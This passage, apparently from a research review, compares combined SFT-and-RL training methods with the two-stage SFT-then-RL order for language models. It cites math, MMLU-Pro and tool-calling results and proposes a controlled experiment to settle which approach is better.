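Both models in the replication were base models. For instruction-tuned models, the best evidence that combining the signals helps still comes from the CHORD experiments, where the token-weighted version beat the best SFT-then-RL run on all three mathematics competitions. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose SFT baselines should be audited, but they did not test it or identify a fault in it.

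Combined training can also harm such a model. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LUFFY, it scored 60.7 on MMLU-Pro but only 2.7 on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which MOER reached 89.1. A score so far below guessing probably means the model stopped giving answers in a form the grader could read. MOER also beat LUFFY on programming, by 38.3 to 33.8. Neither experiment includes SFT followed by RL, so they can't show whether a combined method is better in these settings.

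The largest test of the two-stage order outside mathematics is Amazon's *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (Kolekar, Genc and colleagues, 2026), which trained GPT-OSS 120B to answer advertisers' questions by calling software tools over many steps. The model met all nine of the company's release criteria after 15,000 GPU hours of SFT and another 12,000 of RL on selected skills. RL without SFT did not meet them within 25,000 GPU hours. In that run, nearly every early attempt failed, so GRPO had little to learn from.

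Kolekar and colleagues also decided where to apply RL by measuring how often the teacher's demonstrations were valid and how far the best of 8 attempts by the SFT model exceeded the average attempt. They used SFT alone if the demonstrations were reliable and this gap was small. On such skills, RL changed accuracy only from 95.6% to 95.4%. RL raised accuracy from 84.0% to 95.5% on the task of giving advice without revealing confidential information, where demonstrations were less reliable.

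Selecting skills this way gave better results than RL on all of them and used 43% less RL compute. The main idea behind gates such as HPT's is also to match the training signal to what the model still needs to learn, and here that worked with separate stages. However, Kolekar and colleagues did not test a combined method, so their results show that SFT before RL is useful but not that it is better than mixing the two.

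### The comparison that would decide it

The most useful missing experiment would train two copies of one well-trained SFT model with equal compute, one using GRPO alone and the other using GRPO with demonstrations. A third run would apply the combined method to the model as it was before SFT, with as much compute as SFT and RL together and as many passes over the demonstrations as the two-stage run. The experiment would tune each method's learning rate equally thoroughly and repeat every run with several random seeds.

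Researchers would need to repeat this with perhaps 128, 5,000 and 46,000 demonstrations, on base and instruction-tuned models, and on at least one task besides mathematics. If the copy trained with GRPO alone did as well as the copy that kept its demonstrations, the demonstrations would have provided all their benefit before RL began. If the copy that kept its demonstrations did better, combining the signals would be useful even after sound SFT. The third run would show whether a developer can skip the separate SFT stage.
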